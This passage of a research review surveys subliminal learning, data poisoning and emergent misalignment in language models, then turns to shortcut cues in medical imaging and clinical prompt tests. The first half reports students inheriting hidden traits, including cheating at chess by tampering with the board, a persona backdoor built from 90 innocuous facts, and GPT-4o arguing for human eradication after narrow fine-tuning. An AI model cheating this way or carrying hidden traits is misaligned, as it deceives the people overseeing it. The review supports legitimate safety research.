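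When the teacher is a language model, the student usually sees only the tokens the teacher sampled, not their probabilities. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) extends the derivation to this case by replacing *J*ᵀ*J* with a matrix *F* that accounts for the random choice of tokens. If *F* stays constant and has size *f* along some direction, then after *k* steps the student has covered a share 1 − (1 − η*f*)ᵏ of the teacher's change in that direction, apart from random error. After 1,000 steps, the share is 63% if η*f* = 0.001, but only 1% if η*f* = 0.00001. Random error could easily hide a 1% share, though more examples reduce that error.

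### A direction inside the model

This argument doesn't quite fit the owl experiment. A teacher that only has an owl prompt has unchanged parameters, so Δ is zero. The argument would apply if some change to the parameters could imitate the prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that a simple change to the model's internal activity can imitate it.

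A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured the average change in this activity caused by a prompt such as "You love cats", and used it as the teacher's vector. They then measured how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers had changed the student. During training, the student's change came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's own change along its vector removed more than half of the effect.

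Blank and colleagues also tested 16 animals and found that the better a vector steered the untrained model towards an animal, the more often the trained student named that animal (a rank correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn preferences for those animals.

This account would explain how training on numbers can pass on a preference. Adding the vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which digits it tends to produce, in a way that differs from model to model. A student that learns the vector because it helps predict the digits therefore also learns to favour cats. When Blank and colleagues added a vector from the model OLMo to OLMo itself, OLMo got worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, which is consistent with the failure of preferences to transfer between different models.

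In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the students' change only partly matches the change that the teacher's prompt causes. The cosine between the two averaged 0.63 over 30 students and six traits, and the students had moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction.

### The dispute over training methods

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It keeps each original table of weights *W*₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin tables:

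*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the rank and α sets the strength. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank training. In their experiments it was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found it only under low-rank training. They reported that it also required an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the training step for each parameter separately.

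In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data and reached a different conclusion. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher whose prompt told it to love cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. When Feng, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly.

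The extra sequences had to be new. High-rank students that went through the same 10,000 sequences 40 times still named cats less often than students that saw 25,800 different sequences twice. Gradient descent without an adaptive optimizer also worked with 100,000 different sequences, but not with 10,000 repeated for the same number of steps.

Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with far less data, but they used a stronger teacher. They trained a steering vector to produce a chosen answer and added it as strongly as they could while the teacher still did the number task properly. Steered teachers passed on preferences in all four of their models, whereas prompted teachers had done so in only one.

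| Study | Teacher | Number sequences | Low-rank training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | Transfer | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | Transfer | No transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompted | 25,800 | 87% (rank 1) | 3% |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompted | 500,000 | Strong transfer | Strong transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer |

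The results conflict much less when set out like this. Full fine-tuning seems to need either more data or a stronger signal in each example, so "artifact" is too strong a word. Feng and colleagues think that low ranks, penalties on large weights and larger datasets all push training towards simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. In their tests, penalties raised transfer in high-rank students. But they reported each setting at the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a developer would typically get.

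Nief and colleagues' other finding still holds after this correction. They trained students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, and every example began with Qwen's default system prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"). With that prompt, a rank-32 student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time. With an empty prompt, it did so only 12.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. For cats and eagles, applying the learned change only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. So this set-up does have a sort of cue, a word that appeared in every training example and activates the trait. A safety test that used a different system prompt could miss the trait.

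### More complicated traits

Having a favourite animal is a harmless trait that a short prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more like those developers worry about.

Researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student model on number sequences generated by the teacher, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the female names used to train the teacher, 20.2% of prompts with other female names, and none of the prompts with male names. It had therefore learned part of the teacher's rule from the number sequences.

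A steering vector made another teacher try to cheat in every game of chess. The teacher's opponent was a chess program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this vector.

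Skills passed on less well. One teacher had learned to count letters in lists of words. Training a student on this teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a different LoRA setting. A control student scored 26.6%. In the hardest task, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula.

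In that last task, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position. When it trained on the teacher's text instead, it learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers explained none of the variation. The chess student and the main French student also had access to such probabilities. A company that trains one of its own models on another has this access, but someone who downloads a dataset normally doesn't. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and did not study how common it would be.

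### How close this is to ordinary training

Some parts of these experiments are realistic. Developers train models on text written by other models, and they filter that text first. They also often make several models from one base, so a teacher and student can easily share a starting point. The tests with code and maths solutions resemble this practice much more than the tests with number sequences do.

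Other parts of the setup are less realistic. The teacher had one exaggerated trait, and all of the student's fine-tuning data came from that teacher. A company would normally mix data from many sources, which should dilute any single signal. The proof also depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so it would not apply if the student were built on a new one. The most plausible accident is that a company uses a model with an unnoticed fault, such as cheating on tests, to write training solutions for another model built on the same base. Filtering out bad solutions might not stop the fault from being passed on. None of these experiments shows how often this happens in products.

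Feng and colleagues also tested two methods with more ordinary data. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes answers that hint at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, sometimes when their base model differs from the teacher's. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify by reading the data, so this case is less mysterious than the one with numbers.

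The other method, logit-linear selection, uses an existing collection in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, rather than generating new text. It scores each pair of answers by how much an owl prompt would push the teacher towards the preferred one, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs. A student trained on those pairs can show a preference for owls even when people wrote the answers. The problem comes entirely from the selection, as it did with the rulers. Selecting pairs this way takes deliberate effort, so the result is better evidence about data poisoning than about accidents.

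### Old bird names and other harmless facts

Data can also have wide effects through their ordinary meaning. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were the 19th century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

Each answer in that dataset is harmless, but a person who used all these names would probably have lived long ago. The model seems to have learned to write like such a person, although the researchers had only asked for bird names. This is hard to call a mistake in learning, because nothing in the data limited the old-fashioned style to birds. The pictures of stars and moons likewise left open whether a model should go by shape or by position.

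The researchers then used the effect to make a model harmful. They wrote 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which would identify him on its own. A model fine-tuned on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer might well guess whom the facts described after reading all 90 together, but not when approving them one at a time.

In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He and colleagues studied a different kind of damage, in which fine-tuning on harmless examples makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They searched ordinary instruction data for the examples most likely to have this effect. After fine-tuning on 100 of them, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths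 questions. The result for random examples is a better guide to ordinary practice, because the selected examples came from a search for the worst cases. But a developer who fine-tunes a model only on maths problems might accidentally use data similar to the harmful selection.

Later results are mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, but even the most upvoted answers did so to a lesser degree. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because people wrote the answers.

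Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found almost no such effect from good answers. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Compared with the original models, the controls hardly changed on 3,202 questions outside the subject of the training data. They tracked refusals and loss of ability separately. The two studies differ in models, data and scoring, and it is unclear which difference explains their disagreement. Harmless fine-tuning data can evidently weaken a model's safety, but these controls suggest that broad misalignment is not the usual result.

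### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the original experiment, the task was to write insecure code without warning the user. Surprisingly, GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for the eradication of humanity. The training data do not look safe, because a competent programmer would see the flaws after reading a few examples. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

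One explanation is that the model already has a general notion of a reckless or malicious speaker, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this notion in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after a prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and after one that called the speaker careful. The differences in its internal activity between the two readings lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects, including code.

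Nadaf then blocked those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results are good evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that they explain how the effects of narrow training spread. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so there was no learned behaviour to spread. The experiment covered only one model.

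Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, and found that closer questions got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to act evil did not show this pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, with the same content, cut misalignment by about half on average. However, for three of the four datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which may give a model more room for a harmful answer.

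Zhang and colleagues also consider whether fine-tuning partly erases safety training and lets a model's older behaviour return. They compared how harmless a model's answers to particular questions were before it had any instruction training and after the harmful fine-tune. The correlation was about 0.3, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

These explanations could all be partly true. A persona might exist in the model and still affect some questions more than others. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so no one can yet test the explanations against each other. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can differ greatly in what they do wrong, such as how often they deceive, discriminate or give dangerous advice. A single explanation may therefore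 not fit every model classed as misaligned by its overall rate.

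## Audits of medical image and record models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose or altered the training data, so they knew which cue to look for. Hospital data contain whatever cues ordinary care has left in them, such as a chest drain, an ink mark or the look of pictures from a particular scanner. Researchers who suspect that a medical model uses such a cue often have only existing pictures and records to work with. They have three main ways to check:

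- An external test compares the model's accuracy at the hospital that supplied its training data with its accuracy at another hospital.
- A subgroup test compares its accuracy on different kinds of patients, such as treated and untreated ones.
- Researchers can also train a model to predict something the picture should not reveal, such as which hospital took it. If this works, the pictures contain cues that a diagnostic model could use too.

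All three are observational. Nobody changes the cue to see whether the answer changes, so other explanations often remain possible.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the oldest of these cases, the researchers needed none of the three tests because they could read what the model had learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

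Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than average in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The model had therefore estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs P(death | asthma, sent home). If a hospital sends an asthmatic patient home because the model classifies them as low-risk, the patient loses the intensive care that had kept the death rate low.

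A held-out test could not have revealed the problem, and a test on another hospital's data would have revealed it only if that hospital treated asthmatics differently.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC here is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the rule that asthma lowered risk, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but worried that the networks might have learned similar rules that nobody had noticed, such as one that treated pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but the researchers could correct it by changing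 the weight for asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, but it too linked asthma to lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients who had not had a particular blood test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy, which would make the cue the doctor's decision rather than a measurement of the patient.

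Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on how the model is used. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for insurers, who want to forecast deaths under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The link between asthma and survival would then be a spurious correlation under the deployment definition, because it would no longer hold once the model's advice changed who got intensive care.

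### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The rules inside an image network are harder to read. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used external tests instead. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table shows each neural network's AUC on new X-rays.

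| Training pictures | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues tested the third network on NIH and Mount Sinai pictures mixed together and got an AUC of 0.931, but it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. The 0.931 is misleading because it makes the network's 0.815 at Indiana look like a failure at a new hospital, when the network did no worse there than at the hospitals it had trained on.

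A model can score well on the mixed test by recognising the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. In 73% of random pairs with one picture of each kind, the pneumonia picture is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital. A model that used only the hospital would rank the first group correctly and get half of the second right by chance, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ranked pictures only by hospital.

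A separate network trained to recognise which hospital a picture came from was right on 99.95% of NIH pictures and 99.98% of Mount Sinai pictures. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH pictures, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each picture were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

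Training at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

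None of this proves that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an image came from. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the rate at each hospital varied between sets. The table's hospital-alone column shows the calculated score for a model using only the patient's hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals mixed | AUC, Indiana | AUC from hospital alone |
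|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on the mixed test. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut, since the sets were built to differ only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse at Indiana is weaker. Scores there fell from 0.732 to as low as 0.641, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two scores overlap.

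The model could miss pneumonia in patients at hospitals where the disease is rare. NIH patients made up 8.5% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data. A hospital group could therefore set a threshold that caught 95% of all cases and still miss up to 59% of the cases at NIH.

### Why a lower score at a new hospital is not proof

A model's accuracy can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. Zech and colleagues list several, including differences in how severe the disease is and in how people labelled the images.

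Suppose a model uses only the lungs and has an AUC of 0.95 on severe pneumonia and 0.70 on mild pneumonia. At the first hospital, 80% of cases are severe, so its overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. At the second, 40% are severe, so its overall AUC is 0.80. The same model has a lower AUC at the second hospital even though it uses the intended feature at both.

Labelling errors can have a similar effect. If 20% of the pictures labelled "pneumonia" at the second hospital really show clear lungs, the model can do no better than chance on those, and an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82.

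Both problems could have affected the pneumonia study. Most of the Mount Sinai pictures came from portable machines used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai pictures also counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The experiment with varied rates is therefore more convincing than the drop between hospitals.

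Performance can also fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on X-rays from the collection it had trained on and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution. The collections overlapped in time, but the second ran almost a year longer. Patients, treatment and the virus could all have changed in that year.

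### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air that has leaked into the chest. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a model trained to detect pneumothorax can learn to detect the drain instead.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a model trained on the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed had no drain. The researchers checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result for this kind of model, but it was 0.94 on cases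 with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

The patients most likely to be missed are therefore those who most need a diagnosis. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while one with a drain is already being treated and is usually harmless.

The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If all of them compared pneumothorax cases with the same set of images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. The comparisons may have used slightly different images or labels. The gap between the two groups remains, but its exact size is less certain.

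The gap may also arise because collapses large enough to need a drain are easier to see, although a working drain should have started to reinflate the lung. Removing the drains from the images and rerunning the model would help to separate the two explanations. Training on images without drains also seems feasible. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) describes two systems built after the researchers excluded every image with a drain, and both had AUCs above 0.94. These results show that a model can find a pneumothorax without this cue, but not how the NIH model would have performed, because the data were different.

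Another way to check whether one group of images is simply harder is to have people read the same images. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026) did this for commercial-style detection software, though it looked at cloudy patches in the lung rather than collapsed lungs. In one comparison, readers working without the software found 78.4% of the patches when the X-ray also showed a medical device and 90.2% when it did not. The software alone found 100.0% and 96.7%. Devices made the task harder for people but not for the software, as would be expected if the software treated a device as a sign of illness. But the software's results differed by only 3.3 percentage points, and devices may simply interfere less with its detection than with people's.

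### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for when a single label covers several kinds of case and a model does badly on one of them without anyone noticing. A shortcut is only one possible cause. They also examined a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. The model may have missed more of the subtle fractures simply because they are hard to see.

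In a third collection, of upper-limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the model had an AUC of 0.98 on abnormal X-rays with metal hardware and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. The lower score was partly due to the original labels, which marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the important subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. A reviewer can look through the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but has to recognise the pattern and may overlook rare groups. Software can sort the test pictures into clusters by the model's internal activity and flag those with many errors.

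The third method worked well for chest drains. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Someone comparing the clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The method did not work for the upper-limb images, where 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other had hardware.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the usual methods for improving results in the group a model does worst on need some information about who belongs to which group, and that hospital records often lack it. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between pictures, such as how the machine took them. The network's internal activity may then not separate the pictures by that difference,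 even if the difference still causes errors.

### Ink on skin and COVID-19 X-rays

Surgical ink can be a cue for skin cancer because doctors mark the spots that worry them. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied its effect in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on three sets of pictures, each showing 130 moles or melanomas.

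Ink markings on the skin raised the network's estimate of the probability of melanoma. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that this led to significantly more false alarms on harmless moles. Patients could have unnecessary operations as a result. A network that expects ink could also assign too low a probability to an unmarked melanoma, but the increase in false alarms does not establish that.

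The way researchers assembled COVID-19 data could create an even stronger cue. If a team took all its COVID-19 X-rays from one hospital and all its other X-rays from a second, the hospital would predict the label perfectly, and a model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 1. The same calculation gave 0.86 in the pneumonia study.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), they found that these models could rely on confounding factors instead of signs of COVID-19, so a high score did not show that a model had learned to recognise the disease. The danger is greatest for an infected patient whose X-ray comes from a clinic that the model associates with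 healthy people. That patient could get a false all-clear and infect others.

### Knee X-rays and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, something no doctor would look for in an X-ray. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large research collection. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

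Knee X-rays do not show what people eat, so the networks that predicted diet from them must have used other cues. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers pointed to differences in X-ray equipment and clinic markers. Such cues could help predict diet if, for example, one clinic was in a region where people ate more beans. Attempts to remove them had little success because the networks learned others. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to identify the year an X-ray was taken.

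Choosing something that a picture should not reveal is harder than it seems. A knee X-ray might show a patient's approximate age and weight, and perhaps their sex, all of which may be related to beer drinking. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists demographic traits among the information that researchers can recover from the internal representations of radiology models. Some of the networks' success could therefore come from real features of the knee. That would still be a shortcut, but it would be more likely to work elsewhere than recognising the clinic.

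The danger here is to research rather than diagnosis, because nobody needs an X-ray to find out whether a person drinks beer. If a network had predicted a disease from the same knee X-rays with the same accuracy, its developers might well have announced that they had found an early sign of that disease in the knee. The experiment shows that above-chance accuracy is not enough to support such a claim, but it does not show that any particular diagnostic model uses these cues.

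### Predicting mutations from tissue

The most recent large audit concerns cancer biomarkers, which are molecular features of a tumour, such as mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally find them with molecular tests. Developers hope to predict them from the microscope pictures that pathologists already use, which would be faster and cheaper.

Dawood and colleagues published the audit in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026 as *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers and compared leading methods. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) summarises the work. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026)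 reports that other molecular and clinical factors frequently confounded the predictions.

Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that a tumour can't repair its DNA properly. A model can therefore learn to predict a BRAF mutation by recognising MSI. Subgroup testing can expose this, because when all the tumours in a group have MSI, recognising it doesn't help the model tell which ones have the mutation.

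Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that 120 of those 200 have a BRAF mutation, as do 40 of the other 800. Suppose also that a model recognises MSI perfectly and has learned nothing else.

| Group | BRAF mutation | No mutation | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 120 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Without MSI | 40 | 760 | 0.50 |
| All tumours | 160 | 840 | 0.83 |

The model looks useful on the whole collection but is no better than guessing within either group. It would miss the 40 patients who have the mutation without MSI and wrongly report it in 80 others. Either error could lead to the wrong treatment. An external test would probably not detect the problem, because the link between BRAF and MSI comes from tumour biology rather than one hospital's practices.

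In the real study, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI. The university's statement gives no figure for the fall. According to the statement, the models were just over 80% accurate for certain biomarkers, compared with about 75% from tumour grade alone. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. For those biomarkers, the models were only about five percentage points more accurate than a rating that pathologists already record.

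A model that has learned something specific can still be less accurate within subgroups than across the whole collection. Patients within a group, such as those with high-grade cancers, are more alike, so they are harder for any method to tell apart, including one that uses no shortcuts. Interpreting the fall depends on its size and on whether accuracy remains above chance.

*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review of 110 studies, is more favourable. It concludes that the studies together support the idea that routine tissue pictures contain molecular information that models can extract. This is compatible with the Warwick criticism. A picture that reveals MSI does contain molecular information, including some information about BRAF, but the Warwick researchers object that inferring BRAF from MSI is not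 the same as measuring it, and that overall accuracy cannot show which of these a model is doing. The difference may not matter for a rough first screen, but a doctor choosing a drug for one patient needs to know about that patient's mutation. The Warwick researchers also see a use for the models in research and screening, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

### Errors in stored data and harm to patients

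These audits found model errors on stored images and records, but did not show that patients were harmed. The pneumonia project withheld its neural networks from clinical use, so no patient was sent home because of the networks' dangerous asthma rule. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme. The skin cancer network was approved for clinical use, but the study tested it on a set of images and did not follow patients whose doctors had relied on it.

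To document harm from a shortcut, an investigator would have to show that the model gave a wrong answer because of the cue, that a doctor acted on that answer, and that the patient did worse as a result. A radiologist who looks at the same X-ray may catch the mistake, so the doctor's reliance on the model can't be assumed. Hospitals would need to keep the model's output alongside the final diagnosis and the treatment, and someone would have to test whether the cue caused the error. Without that test, an injury after a missed diagnosis shows that the model was wrong, but not that the cue was the reason.

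A model can be tested on new patients without letting it affect their care. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) describes such a trial, in which software screened 97,651 X-ray studies for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax. According to radiologists' reports, 33 cases met the criteria for an urgent flag and had led to a call to the patient's doctors. The software flagged 24 of these. Radiologists had described eight of the nine it missed as small, suspected or uncertain, so most of the misses could be due to difficult images rather than a shortcut.

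## Altered-input tests of language models on clinical questions

The hospital audits mostly used existing images and records, but researchers testing language models can edit the question. Some tests, called invariance tests, keep the clinical facts and change only something that should not affect the answer, such as the spacing. Others remove information needed to answer, such as the X-ray the question is about, to see whether the model answers anyway.

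The test gives a model a question and an edited version of it, then compares the part of each reply that matters, such as whether it says "see a doctor" or "stay at home". Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so their advice can change even when the question doesn't. Researchers therefore need to ask the original question more than once to measure how often the advice changes anyway, and subtract that from the rate of change after the edit.

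### Typing errors, tone and gender

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of edit to patients' messages. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out sex-specific illnesses, such as ovarian cancer. In one case, where a patient reports a rash, the "colourful" version begins "Oh god", the "uncertain" version begins "I think", and the version with typing errors mentions the past "feWw days".

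The researchers gave the messages to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They used the smaller Llama to record whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or other resource. The table covers the advice about managing at home. Its figures are percentage points above the rate of change when the researchers asked the original question again. The "away" column is the first column minus the second, which assumes both are shares of all cases.

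| Edit | All changes | Towards staying at home | Away from staying at home | Wrongly towards staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.93 | 6.52 | 6.41 | 5.90 |
| Uncertain language | 9.78 | 3.01 | 6.77 | 2.27 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 2.67 | 5.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 4.31 | 3.28 |
| Typing errors | 7.01 | 0.96 | 6.05 | 1.79 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.05 |
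| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.09 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 0.81 | 4.57 |
| All capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 1.86 | 2.94 |

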